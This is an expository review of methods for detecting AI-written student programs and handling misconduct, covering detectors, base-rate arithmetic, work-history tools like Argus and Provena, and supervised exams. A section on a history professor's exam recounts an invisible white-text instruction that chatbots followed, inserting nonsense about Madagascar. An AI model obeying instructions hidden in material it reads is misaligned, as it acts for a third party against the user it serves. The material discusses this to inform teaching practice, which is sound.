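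Asking a chatbot whether code is AI-written is no safer. Leinonen and Denny gave GPT-4o student answers to two short C tasks, mixed with answers GPT-4o had written, and asked for a yes or no on whether each was AI-written. It flagged 5% of the AI answers on one task and 42% on the other, compared with 1% and 3% of the students' answers. When they asked for a percentage instead, AI code got higher figures, but the students' code averaged 60% on one task and 73% on the other. A teacher who read those figures as probabilities would suspect the average student. Leinonen and Denny mention a professor in Texas who failed more than half a class because ChatGPT had wrongly identified their papers as its own work.

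Detectors trained on a particular course did far better. Racovan and colleagues report that Ramachandra and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99, and the Tokyo models were more than 99% accurate. When Baek and colleagues applied their detector to past classes, it flagged almost none of the submissions from 2022 and over 40% of those from 2024. The low figure for 2022 suggests few false positives on work from before chatbots were common. The accuracy of the 2024 figure is harder to judge because nobody knows who wrote those submissions.

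Maity and colleagues got a much worse result on student code. Five groups at a data-science hackathon each submitted a Python notebook, with chat logs showing which parts came from AI. The AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.64. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the method detected 6% to 8% of the AI-written code, compared with the 5% that flagging code at random would have detected. Five notebooks are a tiny sample, and a score designed to detect training data can also flag lines copied from a website.

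A larger study found a similar result, though its code came from public repositories and not from students. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six predictability scores on code by recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On average across six kinds of AI involvement, the scores had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.52, which is about chance. Existing trained detectors did better, at 0.72 to 0.82, and the researchers' own detector reached 0.85.

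### Known assignments and new ones

A detector built from a course's past assignments is trained on hundreds of student and AI solutions to the same task. It might learn, say, that AI solutions to assignment 4 usually put the calculation in a separate function and that students' solutions rarely do. That pattern is useful while the course sets assignment 4, but it may not help with the assignment that replaces it. Racovan and colleagues criticize the Riverside detector for this limitation. It relies on assignments that stay the same from term to term and on examples from Google's and OpenAI's models.

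In *MultiAIGCD*, Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025) measured how much such changes matter. They used 800 programming problems, human solutions from 2021 or earlier, and solutions by six AI systems in Java, Python and Go. They trained three detectors and tested them only on problems that were not in the training data.

| What the test contained | F1 |
|---|---|
| New problems, with familiar AI systems and languages | 0.89–0.98 |
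| Code from an AI system missing from the training data | 0.67–0.92 |
| A programming language missing from the training data | 0.07–0.82 |
| Faulty human programs that an AI system had repaired | 0.61–0.86 |

The top row shows that a detector can still work on new problems if everything else stays the same. The score for an unfamiliar AI system makes the detector look worse than it is, because that test had far fewer AI programs for each human one, which lowers F1 even when the detector works equally well. The drop for an unfamiliar language is too large to be explained by the mix of programs.

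Most published tests do not include such changes. *AICD Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for testing detectors mostly on data similar to their training data, and offers two million examples from 77 models in nine languages. Xu and colleagues, who used this benchmark, think detectors do poorly on unfamiliar code mainly because of the data they are trained on, not because of how they work.

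If that is right, a course could retrain its detector whenever it changes an assignment. It could easily generate AI solutions, but human ones would be harder to find because a task first set in 2026 has no submissions from before ChatGPT. Ramachandra and colleagues found that their models still worked when some AI-written code had slipped into the training data, which makes the shortage of known human solutions less of an obstacle.

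Whatever the training, code that someone has edited is harder to detect.

### How many of the flags are wrong

A false positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of accusations are wrong. The share of wrong flags also depends on how many programs are AI-written to begin with. If that fraction is *p*, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, then

share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

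If AI wrote 240 of the 600 submissions for an assignment, a detector that catches 9% of AI-written programs, slightly better than the hackathon result, would flag about 22 of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would also flag 18 of the 360 programs that students wrote themselves. A teacher who accused all 40 students would be wrong about nearly half of them and would miss 218 of the 240 AI-written programs.

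| AI-written programs (of 600) | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 9% | 5% | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| 60 | 9% | 5% | 5 | 27 | 17% |
| 240 | 98% | 2% | 235 | 7 | 97% |
| 60 | 98% | 2% | 59 | 11 | 84% |

The last two rows assume that a detector performs as well in class as it did on a balanced test, where its F1 was 0.98. Even then, when only a tenth of the programs are AI-written, about one in six flagged programs is an honest student's work.

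False positives also add up over a term. The Purdue course has 13 assignments. If a detector has a 2% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an honest student has a 23% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.98¹³). Among 360 honest students, that is about 83 people. At a 5% false positive rate, almost half would be flagged at least once.

Wrong flags may not be independent, because a student's coding style tends to persist. A student who learned to program elsewhere may write in the same unusual way every week. In the extreme case, the 2% of wrong flags would fall on the same seven students each time. Far fewer students would be under suspicion than if the flags were independent, but each would have 13 flags. A teacher could easily mistake these for overwhelming evidence, although repeated flags with the same cause add much less evidence than they seem to.

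### Who gets the wrong flags

A detector's error rate can differ widely between languages, and an average can hide this. In Demirok and colleagues' test on new problems, the detector that was usually best wrongly flagged 3% of human programs in Java, 6% in Python and 8% in Go. In a harder test, where the AI systems had corrected programs that produced wrong output, another detector wrongly flagged 29% of human programs in Java and Python and 58% in Go. If a department uses one threshold for all its courses, honest students in some courses may therefore be much more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in others.

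Style checks are more likely to cast suspicion on students who studied programming at school or read ahead than on classmates who know only the lectures. Some instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (2026) still rely on features not taught in the course to spot AI use, but the paper warns that strict enforcement could penalise students who learned those features elsewhere. Racovan and colleagues also include students retaking the course among those at risk.

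There is less evidence about students who work in languages other than English. Leinonen and Denny cite a test in which eight detectors were less accurate on code and on non-English text. Comments and variable names are partly ordinary language, so a detector trained on English-speaking students' programs could give different results for a class in Tartu. A department can check this by running a detector on its students' work from before 2022, because nearly every flag on that work would be a mistake. Xu and colleagues did something similar with 19,445 older files from public repositories. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, their detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them.

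### Watermarks

With a watermark, instructors wouldn't have to guess from style, because the AI system would mark its own output. In one common design, the system uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. These should make up about half of any text without the watermark, so a much higher share suggests that the text is watermarked.

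Watermark detection works well when the writer has many free choices. If 140 of 200 free choices fall in the half the watermark favours, chance is practically ruled out. In a short program, the language and the task dictate most tokens, leaving perhaps 20 free choices. At least 14 of those 20, the same proportion, will fall in the favoured half by chance in about 6% of unmarked programs, so a teacher who acted on that result would wrongly accuse about one in 17 honest students.

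Leinonen and Denny note that watermarks are not widely accessible and that earlier research found them very fragile for code. Teachers would also need AI companies to add watermarks and provide a way to check for them. Even then, a program without a watermark would not necessarily be the student's own work.

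## Detecting AI use from the work history, and proving misconduct

A work history is a record of how a student wrote a program. In some courses it contains a version saved each time the student ran the program, and in others it contains every keystroke and its time. If one student writes a program over three evenings and another pastes in the same program ten minutes before the deadline, their work histories will differ even though their submissions are identical.

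*Detecting possible cheating in programming courses using drastic code change* describes a student's work on an exercise to find the largest of three numbers. The first saved versions show the program developing normally until the student gets stuck on inputs with equal values. The last version is a different program, which the researchers found online. A teacher who saw only that short, correct version would have no reason to suspect cheating.

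Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, trained models to identify who wrote a program and measured how much the work history helped. On entries to Kick Start, a programming contest, the model's first guess was right 93.8% of the time, perhaps because contestants tend to reuse their own templates. On student coursework, it was right 9.4% of the time using the final code alone, and 23.3% when the timing and size of each saved change were added. Adding the history also raised the AUC for judging whether two programs had the same author from 0.556, barely better than guessing, to 0.752. These models detect a mismatch between a program and a student, which can have causes other than AI, and Horváth considers them fit only to support a teacher's decision.

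### How Argus scores a history

Argus, the system that Racovan and colleagues built for their C course at Purdue, collects work histories when students compile their code. Students work on a university server, where a single command compiles their program, runs it against hidden tests and saves a copy of the code. Staff tell students about the saved copies, and a notice also appears in the command's output. In spring 2026 the server saved 381,748 versions for 7,769 submissions, or about 49 per submission.

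Every version of Argus looks for C features that the course doesn't teach and for departures from the course's style. One example is the inline function, which professional programmers use to make programs run faster but a small homework program doesn't need. Another is a comment naming an AI model, which a student has copied along with the code. Staff chose the weight of each indicator by giving old assignments to AI systems and noting what appeared in the answers. The H-score is the sum of the weighted counts.

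Argus then adjusts for what is normal in the class. Suppose an assignment leads almost everyone to use an unusual library function twice. Argus subtracts the class's 10th-percentile count, here 2, from every student's count, so only further uses matter. It also scales each weight by the inverse of the indicator's frequency in the class, so a feature found in 5% of programs counts ten times as much as one found in 50%. These adjustments protect students who are only doing what the assignment asks. But once half the class submits AI-written code, features typical of that code start to look normal too, so recent scores may understate AI use.

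Timing also adds to the score. Argus compares the time between a student's first saved version and the final submission with a threshold based on the usual length of a solution. It also looks for bursts, which are saved versions with at least 30 new lines, added at 15 or more lines a minute. Adding 45 lines in two minutes triggers this rule, but adding them over ten minutes or pasting 25 lines at a time does not.

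Staff can see how the score changed while the student worked. If it climbs and then drops just before the deadline, the student may have removed code that looked suspicious. Racovan and colleagues found that intermediate versions often contain more indicators than the final one.

### Six spring semesters at Purdue

Racovan and colleagues ran Argus on 42,695 submissions from 3,893 student-semesters, counting a student once for each semester. The same instructor taught all six offerings, with similar homework and exams. Students took the exams on paper, under supervision and without notes, and the two midterms required writing a lot of code.

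| Spring semester | Average H-score | Correlation of H-score with exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | +0.161 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

(The 2020 correlation uses only the first midterm, because the pandemic replaced the later exams with a project.)

A correlation of −0.537 means that H-scores account for about 29% of the variation in exam marks. Over all six semesters, students with an average H-score of 0 to 4 got 73.6% in the exams, while those above 50 got 42.5%. Students who gave up the course after the first midterm also had higher H-scores, averaging 19.5 in 2026, compared with 11.4 for those who stayed.

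In 2026 staff also read the histories themselves, for the 300 students with the highest scores and anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. Three reviewers judged each student separately and then met to agree, with instructions to give extreme benefit of the doubt. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm, or 45.7%.

| Students in spring 2026 | Average exam mark |
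|---|---|
| Not flagged | 73.5% |
| All flagged students | 61.9% |
| Flagged on 1 assignment | 69.4% |
| Flagged on 2 | 65.0% |
| Flagged on 5 | 59.0% |
| Flagged on 6 | 53.5% |
| Flagged on 8 or more | 54.4% |

### What the scores from before ChatGPT can show

Nobody in the 2020 or 2022 classes could have used ChatGPT, so a high score from those years would be a false alarm. Racovan and colleagues take the low average scores as a sign that there were few false alarms. This is a sensible test, and many detectors have never been tested this way. The low averages show that students in 2022 rarely wrote C the way AI systems do now.

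The low averages from earlier semesters are weaker evidence about how many of the 267 flags are wrong. An average near zero can hide a few very high scores, and the highest scores in earlier semesters were between 40 and 45, well above the 2026 average. If the 2020 or 2022 class had a score like that, at least one student got it without a chatbot. No one reviewed the older histories by hand either, so the low averages reflect the H-score and not the human judgment that produced the flags. The reviewers could fix this with fairly little work by reading a few hundred histories from 2022 mixed in with new ones, without knowing which were which. Every flag on an old history would count as an error.

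The way honest students write code may also have changed since 2022. Someone who learns C partly by asking a chatbot for explanations will pick up some of its coding style, such as inline functions, without having copied anything.

The low averages for 2023 and 2024 are also odd. Racovan and colleagues conclude that AI use was not yet widespread in the course, but students at Illinois were pasting in ChatGPT's answers by spring 2023, and a year later the correlation with exam marks at Purdue was already negative. Staff developed Argus in 2026, so its indicators may fit recent AI systems better than those students had in 2024. In that case, part of the steep rise to 11.9 comes from Argus itself.

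### Weaker students or lost learning

Flagged students scored 11.6 points lower in the exams, but, as in the earlier studies, weaker students may have used AI more. That could also explain why marks fell as the number of flagged assignments rose.

The separate exams give some support to this explanation. In 2026 the H-score had a correlation of −0.518 with the first midterm and −0.522 with the second. If delegating homework wore away students' skill week by week, the link should have been clearly stronger by the second exam. Besides, each student's H-score is an average over all 13 assignments, and homework from April cannot have lowered a mark from earlier in the semester. Much of the gap seems to have been there early on. (The correlation with the final exam was weaker, at −0.311, but that exam had less coding in it.)

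The average exam mark, however, suggests that some students did learn less. If AI had only separated weak students from strong ones, the class average would have stayed the same, but it appears to have dropped by around 5 points. The figures for flagged and unflagged students give an average of about 68% for the 2026 class. Students with H-scores of 0 to 4, who must have made up nearly all of the early classes, averaged 73.6%. A harder exam or a weaker intake could also have lowered the average, and Racovan and colleagues don't give the averages year by year.

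Both explanations are probably true to some degree. Purdue could help separate them by comparing students who had similar marks on the first exam, as the Illinois researchers did. Under either explanation, the exam gap is of little use to a teacher deciding about one student, because an honest student who finds programming hard would also be likely to get a low exam mark.

### What timing and keystrokes add

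Saved versions of a program show what changed between saves, but not how. More detailed records can show whether a student pasted 40 new lines at once or typed them over half an hour.

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) used recordings of programmers working with an AI assistant, with the code saved every 15 to 45 seconds. Intervals that included AI code added 188 characters on average, and other intervals added 51. For comparison, only 0.2% of 1,331 work histories from students in a 2019 programming course contained a single insertion of more than 100 characters.

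Davalos and Zhang then tested whether a model could recognise a student who pastes in a whole program and tidies it up. No public data contain this behaviour, so they simulated it, with one or two large insertions near the start followed by small edits. The model detected nearly all of the simulated cases and misclassified 1 of 219 real histories. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to how they designed the simulation, since they made the simulated students work in an unusual way.

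The model was much worse at distinguishing programmers who used some AI from those who used none, with F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.59 for the two groups. Davalos and Zhang welcome this, because students should not be flagged for permitted AI use. It would be a drawback in a course that bans AI altogether.

Students can avoid a large paste by retyping the AI's answer. Davalos and Zhang expect that steady retyping would defeat any method that relies on timing alone. But people copying a text tend to type from top to bottom, while people working out a program go back, delete things and try again. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, describe an earlier analysis of one project in a Python course at North Carolina State University. Most students whose work instructors found highly suspicious had typed it rather than pasted it, but they still stood out because they spent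 little time on it and rarely went back. The instructors' suspicion does not prove that those students had copied. A student, or a coding agent working for one, could also fake the deletions and retries.

At Tartu, students in the introductory Python course write their programs in Thonny, an editor for beginners that keeps a log. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (Taveter and Lepp, 2026) presents a viewer that replays a student's session and marks pauses, errors and test runs. It shows whether pasted text came from the student's own files or from outside Thonny, which matters because programmers often copy their own code. It also shows how much of the program existed when the student first ran it, since it is unusual for a beginner to write 80 lines before running any of them.

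Five teachers tried the viewer in a course with 160 students and found it useful for seeing how a student had reached a solution. Taveter and Lepp also tested the viewer on logs from known plagiarism cases. It flagged all of them, but they do not report how often it flags honest work. Logs can also be copied. In the viewer's sample class list, two people have the same start and end times, 1,259 events each, and identical counts of runs and errors.

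### Being recorded

Provena, the tool at North Carolina State, is an add-on for the editor Visual Studio Code that records every keystroke. In spring 2026 the course required all 158 students to install it. Tran and colleagues analysed survey answers from 73 of them.

Most did not mind. Only 18% often thought about being monitored, 22% felt pressure from it, and 70% would happily go on using the tool if it had no bugs. Their main worry was that someone would misread the record. Half were concerned that Provena might take their normal habits for cheating. One student felt a need "to be right the first time", and another was afraid that getting the code right at the first try would look suspicious. Neither fear is good for someone learning to program. (Price, who designed Provena, advised on the study but did not code the answers. Students who disliked the tool may also have been less inclined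 to reply.)

Recording may discourage some cheating. *Plagiarism Deterrence in CS1 Through Keystroke Data* (Hart, Mano and Edwards, 2023) found over two terms that students plagiarised less when they had to submit keystroke logs with their code. In the Provena survey, 51% agreed that the tool deterred them from getting unauthorised help, but only 37% thought it deterred their classmates, and 60% still believed such help was fairly common. The two instructors did not use Provena to accuse anyone that semester, though only one had told students it would not be used that way.

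If a student writes code in another editor, it reaches the official record as one large paste or not at all. The North Carolina course gave 10% of each homework mark for a log with at least ten events, so a student could lose marks because an upload failed. Some students had failed uploads during the pilot. Taveter and Lepp note that their viewer depends on a rule that everyone works in Thonny and hands in the log. Even with that rule, a missing log shows only that the student broke it or that the software failed.

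Starter code causes similar trouble. Tran and colleagues describe a keystroke tool that let students check their own files for signs of plagiarism. It flagged nearly every file because the teacher had told students to begin each assignment by pasting in code. Almost all of these files contained large insertions, which were very rare in the 2019 histories, so a threshold set for one course can be useless in another.

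Some tools collect more than code. *Editrail* (2026) combines a keystroke log with a browser extension that monitors students' use of ChatGPT. This gives a teacher better evidence of where the code came from, but it may also capture private conversations, such as a student's questions about an illness or a quarrel at home. A course may not need this much data. Davalos and Zhang got their programming results using only the sizes and times of changes, from snapshots up to 45 seconds apart, and Purdue saves a version only when the student runs the command.

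### From a flag to a conversation

The staff who run these tools do not treat a flag as proof. Purdue's policy requires a person to review every case before anyone takes action. Even among the 150 students with the highest H-scores, reviewers found four with too little evidence to act on. In some of these cases, the burst was text copied from the assignment description. In others, the student used untaught features so consistently that earlier programming experience was the more likely explanation.

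Reviewers can also count one event several times without noticing. If a student writes a program in another editor and pastes it into the server, the history shows a burst and a very short working time. If that student learned C at school, the program also contains features the course hasn't taught. The three signs seem to confirm each other, but all have an innocent explanation.

The CS1 teachers at Riverside developed a weekly routine for detecting AI use. They first sorted students by points earned per minute of work. In a class of 100, this usually identified about five who had scored well suspiciously fast. The teachers looked through those students' programs for odd or changing style. If they found none and the saved versions looked normal, they assumed the student was simply quick. They also checked for programs that were nearly complete at the first run, and sometimes for logins from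 two places at once.

When suspicion remained, Vahid and colleagues wrote to ask the student about the work, without making an accusation, and offered to talk by email or video. This gave the student a chance to offer an innocent explanation. None of the 30 students who admitted cheating contested it later, and nearly all received an F for the course.

An admission is better evidence than any score, though it is weaker if the student expects a lighter penalty for confessing. Students' answers to questions about their code are harder to judge. In the Sydney experiment, students who had worked without AI scored only 52% on questions about their own programs two days later, so a teacher who asks about homework from three weeks ago should expect honest students to have forgotten a good deal of it. A student who had a chatbot write the program, meanwhile, may have studied it carefully the night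 before the interview. Interviews can count toward the grade as a test of what the student understands now, but a misconduct case must establish who wrote the code.

### How sure a university has to be

The standard of proof is how certain a university must be before it finds a student guilty. Many universities use the balance of probabilities, which means misconduct must be more likely than not. Some require clear and convincing evidence, which is a stricter test.

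"More likely than not" is a low standard of proof when there are hundreds of cases. If findings against 267 students were each 90% likely to be right, about 27 of the students would be innocent. At 95% about 13 would be, and at 99% about 3. As with detectors, the chance that a flag is right also depends on how common AI use is in the class, but a student shouldn't need a better defence because many classmates cheated.

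Davalos and Zhang go further than most and argue that a flag from timing data cannot substantiate a finding of misconduct at all. A student who drafts offline, dictates, or pastes in a teacher's template can produce the same timeline as one who cheats. They want universities to tell students in advance what the system logs, show them the timeline the teacher sees, and check a tool's error rates for different groups before using it, because second-language writers, for example, pause and type differently.

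Access to the timeline matters most on appeal. A score of 38 alone gives a student nothing specific to rebut, but a student who can see that the score comes from a burst at 9:14 p.m. can produce the file from the other editor, with its own dates. Several students in the Provena survey valued the tool because it would let them prove their innocence. However, a panel that gets used to complete histories may start to hold a gap against the student. Because the university is making the accusation, it should have to show more than that the student can't disprove it.

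In the Texas case, a professor failed students using ChatGPT's answer as evidence, though ChatGPT had no way to check whether that answer was true.

### Instructions hidden in the assignment

Some teachers set a trap instead of judging style or timing. The best-documented recent case comes from a history course. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reports that Jason Gibson of Alcorn State University set an online midterm question about the Industrial Revolution. Gibson added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to mention Madagascar in a way that made no sense. Anyone who copied the question into a chatbot copied the instruction too. Of 35 students, 32 handed in answers with lines such as "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon".

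A programming teacher could hide a request in an assignment for an unused variable with a strange name. An honest student would almost never produce one by chance, whereas many honest students use a type of loop the course hasn't taught. A teacher can also explain the evidence to a panel in one sentence.

Even so, Gibson got at least one case wrong. All 32 students failed that part of the midterm, and two contested the result. According to the Korean news site iNews24, one showed that they had been using dark mode, and Gibson corrected the grade. White text is visible on a dark background, so the student had probably read the instruction as part of the question and followed it. A screen reader might also read the hidden text aloud to a blind student. The mistake might have stood if Gibson had not shown the class where the text was and invited complaints.

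The trap also catches only careless students, since anyone who reads the answer before submitting it will delete the nonsense. A chatbot may also point out the strange request unprompted, and after one well-publicised case, the next class will know to look for it. Planted instructions therefore seem useful as an occasional check at most, and a teacher who uses them has to deceive the honest students too.

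### When nearly half the class is flagged

Argus makes the first stage of enforcement faster. Each of the three reviewers spent about 8 hours on the 2026 class, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Reviewing a history without the tool took 10 minutes or more.

The work in the later stages does not shrink in the same way. Vahid and colleagues needed 1 to 2 hours for each student they penalised, which they describe as far less than before. At that rate, the 267 students whom staff flagged in Racovan and colleagues' study would take 267 to 534 hours, or roughly 7 to 13 weeks of full-time work for one person, for one course in one semester. Contested hearings would add more time. Racovan and colleagues do not say how many of the 267 admitted anything or were found responsible, so 45.7% is the share that staff flagged, not a rate of proven misconduct.

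A department in this position can choose to pursue only the worst cases, but then two students who did much the same thing get different treatment depending on which side of the cutoff they fall on. It can offer lighter penalties for quick confessions, which puts pressure on innocent students who don't want to spend a term fighting. Or it can stop bringing cases. The instructors at North Carolina State filed many misconduct reports in earlier semesters, which took up a disproportionate amount of their time. In spring 2026 they rarely filed any, and deducted marks for code constructs that the class had not covered.

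That rule is quick to apply and needs no hearing, but students can easily get around it by telling a chatbot to use only what the course has taught. It also takes marks from students who use techniques they learned elsewhere, without anyone having to show that they cheated.

Racovan and colleagues defend a cautious approach by arguing that a missed case affects only the student's own learning, while a false accusation can do lasting damage. They are right about false accusations, but a missed case also leaves a grade on the transcript that the next teacher will trust. Staff at Purdue deliberately let doubtful cases go, so some of the 317 unflagged students presumably used AI as well. Even if the university upheld all 267 cases, it would still not know which of the other 317 students did their own homework.

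## Supervised exams

Purdue can trust its exam marks much more than its homework marks because staff watch students take the exams. A supervised exam bases the mark on the student's own skill without the university having to accuse anyone of cheating.

Supervision has to establish who is taking the exam and what help they have while they work, so holding the exam in a classroom is not enough. Princeton students took exams unsupervised under an honour code from 1893 until May 2026, when the faculty voted to put proctors in every exam room (Gioino, 2026, *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*).

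### Two exams at Brown

Marks on exams taken at home can differ greatly from marks on supervised exams, as a case from economics shows. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown University and wounded nine. Some students were still afraid to enter a classroom the following spring, so the economist Roberto Serrano let an advanced class take its closed-book midterm at home. Of the 86 students, 40 scored 100, and the average was 96. Earlier averages had ranged from 65 to 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. Dozens of students gave the same roundabout proof that ChatGPT produced, although a much simpler one existed.

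Serrano then moved the final into a classroom. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that the exam lasted three hours and the average was 48.6. Only 59 students took it. Gioino and Svrluga write that the other 27 dropped the course, while TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* and The Decoder report that 18 dropped it and nine missed the exam.

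The exams had different questions and time limits, so the fall from 96 to 48.6 does not measure how much students gained by cheating. Fear of taking the exam in a classroom may also have lowered some marks and kept some students away. Earlier classes are a better comparison. According to TechSpot, their averages never fell below 65, which is at least 16 points above this class's 48.6. But this class was almost three times the usual size, perhaps because the syllabus had promised take-home exams, so it may have attracted weaker students.

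The absence of 27 students from the final does not explain most of the drop in marks. Of the 27, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. Whatever the other five scored, the 59 who stayed must have averaged at least 93 on the midterm, so their average fell by more than 40 points. If all 27 had taken the final and scored 100, the class average would still have been only 64.7. More likely, they would have made the actual average lower.

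Together with the shared proof, this is strong evidence of widespread cheating, but it is of little help in judging any one student. An honest student could do much worse in three hours in a classroom than with unlimited time at home. TechSpot concludes from a chart of the marks that probably only two of the 59 worked without AI.

### Handwritten code

With paper exams, staff don't have to control what software students use. Texas A&M University moved its first-year engineering exams, which include coding, from computers to paper in 2024. Staff had supervised the computer exams in person, but some students still used generative AI. *Stepping Back from a Digital Age* (White, 2025) compares the last autumn of computer exams with the first autumn of paper exams.

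| | Autumn 2023, computer | Autumn 2024, paper |
|---|---|---|
| Average on exam 1 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| Average on exam 2 | 58.6 | 67.0 |
| Misconduct reports, all work | 25 | 1 |
| Misconduct reports about exams | 7 | 1 |

Marks did not fall when students lost access to AI. They would have fallen if many students had depended on it during exams. But the exams differed and the college had expanded tutoring, so the figures do not show that paper exams improve performance. White calls the misconduct data speculative. Eighteen of the 2023 misconduct reports were not directly about exams, so the new exam format does not obviously explain why such reports disappeared. Computer exams had also made misconduct easier to prove, so some of the fall in reports may reflect weaker detection.

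Paper exams take a lot of work to mark. Zilles, West and colleagues (2019), in *Every University Should Have a Computer-Based Testing Facility*, object to having teaching assistants "compile" students' code in their heads. Students cannot run their programs either, so a paper exam tests whether they can predict what code does but not whether they can use an error message to fix it. Critics quoted in Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback* (2026) say that handwritten exams disadvantage many learners.

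### Testing centres

A testing centre is a supervised computer room that many courses share. The University of Illinois opened one in 2014. Its computers have filtered network access, and students may not bring phones, notes or their own calculators. In a programming exam they can compile, test and debug their code before submitting it. George Washington University's *Computing and Testing Lab* describes a similar arrangement, with editors and compilers but no general internet access.

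Students at Illinois choose their own exam time within a window of a few days, so a small room can serve a large class. Students who take the exam early could tell others what was on it, so teachers write short programs, called question generators, that produce many versions of a question. One student might have to count the even numbers in a list while another adds up the numbers above ten. Zilles and colleagues cite a study in which students gained no significant advantage from sharing information when the numbers varied and each question was drawn from a pool of two to four.

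In 2019 the centre had 85 seats and gave over 50,000 exams a semester. *Reflections on 10 years of Operating a Computer-based Testing Facility* (Sosnowski, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that by autumn 2023 it was taking more than 90,000 bookings. It now has nearly 300 seats and gives over 200,000 exams a year, according to the University of Illinois Computer-Based Testing Facility's *History*. In 2024 about 60 part-time student employees did most of the supervising, and four full-time staff trained and managed them.

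Sosnowski and colleagues estimate the cost at about $2 per exam, so supervised tests alongside all 13 assignments for Purdue's 584 students would cost roughly $15,000. Pursuing the flagged cases might take 267 to 534 hours of staff time. But Illinois's 2019 estimate excluded space and utilities, and a new centre would at first lack the same economies of scale. Every room needs two proctors, so supervision costs $1.21 per seat-hour in the 33-seat room and $0.40 in the 100-seat room. Teachers also have to write the question generators, and one teacher warned that this work is easy to underestimate.

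Fewer than 0.05% of exam bookings since 2018 have led to an actionable misconduct case. At that rate, a semester with 90,000 exams would have fewer than 45 cases. These figures include only the cheating that staff caught.

Berkeley opened a 100-seat testing centre on 31 August 2026, after starting with one final exam for about 230 students in 2023. In *Computer-Based Testing at UC Berkeley*, Fox reports bookings of nearly 40,000 student-exam-hours for the autumn, or about 400 hours per seat. Fox leads the project with Dan Garcia, whose CS 10 course had the 35% failure rate. Fox acknowledges that letting students take exams at different times has drawbacks. Staff cannot answer questions about unclear wording during the exam, students cannot bring paper notes, and all exams must fit slots of the same length.

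### Students' own laptops and remote proctoring

Many departments have no testing centre. *Securing Bring-Your-Own-Device (BYOD) Programming Exams* (2020) argues that dedicated labs need too much investment to be practical for large exams, and considers students' own laptops as the alternative. Staff can still check identities and watch the room, but they have less control over the software and files on each machine. They may require a lockdown browser, which blocks other programs during the exam. A course also needs spare machines for students whose laptop fails or who do not own a suitable one.

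Short tests make supervised exams easier to manage. Staff of a large CS1 course at the University of California San Diego give weekly ten-minute tests on students' laptops in any available room. *Designing and Implementing Skill Tests at Scale* (Markova, Kasam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of students preferred these tests to the midterm they replaced, and that final exam performance held steady.

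In remote proctoring, a person or a program watches the student through a webcam and often monitors the screen too. During the pandemic, the Illinois centre supervised nearly 6,000 exams a week this way for 150 classes, Rathore reported in *Overflow of online exams leaves University searching for proctors*. The Daily Illini's *University proctoring facility reaches hiring goal; Proctorio draws continued resistance* (2020) reported that the centre had 75 proctors that autumn and that many students wanted the university to drop Proctorio, a commercial proctoring product.

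Remote proctoring is the weakest of these forms of supervision because the student controls both the room and the computer, and the proctor sees only what the camera and software show. Zilles and colleagues also estimated that commercial proctoring cost about ten times as much per exam as their centre. Its main advantage is that it reaches students who cannot come to campus. For some of these students, Illinois instead opened a three-computer site in Chicago, where they were on internships.

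Duke University's *Authentic Assessment over Surveillance* (2025) argues that lockdown browsers and remote proctoring put surveillance before trust, and recommends more realistic tasks instead. The objection is strongest when the camera is in a student's bedroom. Students at the Illinois centre were surprisingly positive about security cameras there. Realistic tasks may well be better for learning, but if students do them unobserved, instructors can't be sure who did the work.

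### Courses built on frequent tests

An exam that counts for most of the grade depends heavily on one day. Some courses spread the supervised work over the term instead.

| Course | Supervised tests | Role in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| CS1, San Diego | Weekly, 10 minutes | Replace a midterm |
| Theory of computation, Guangzhou | Weekly, 30 minutes | 30%, with 70% for the final exam |
| Introductory Python, Norway | One for each of nine modules | Modules passed determine the grade |
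| CS2 course that added retakes | Two in class, each with a retake | 55% for all supervised work |

The Guangzhou course, at a campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, has no lectures or homework. Students learn from prepared materials and AI before each closed-book test. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 201 of 251 test papers earned at least 100 of the 130 available points, enough for full credit. The tests gave students a reason to keep up, but because so many papers earned full credit, it was mostly the final exam that distinguished stronger students from weaker ones.

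AI agents drafted the tests and did the first round of marking, and the instructor checked their work. Liu and colleagues estimate that teaching the course again would take the instructor 4–5 hours a week, compared with 7–10 for a traditional course. They did not log these hours, and they left out the initial setup. The course had only about 20 students and no control group, and the work to be marked was proofs rather than programs.

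*Self-Paced Assessment Approach Combining Robustness Against and Learning with Generative AI* (Sindre and Hansen, 2026) describes a Python course for trainee science teachers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The course uses mastery learning, so students work at their own pace but must master each module before starting the next. Each module requires a score of at least 90% on a supervised test and an approved addition to a programming project, for which students may use AI. Completing five modules earns the lowest pass, an E, and completing all nine earns an A. Most students rated the course better than the others they were taking, but classes had fewer than 50 students.

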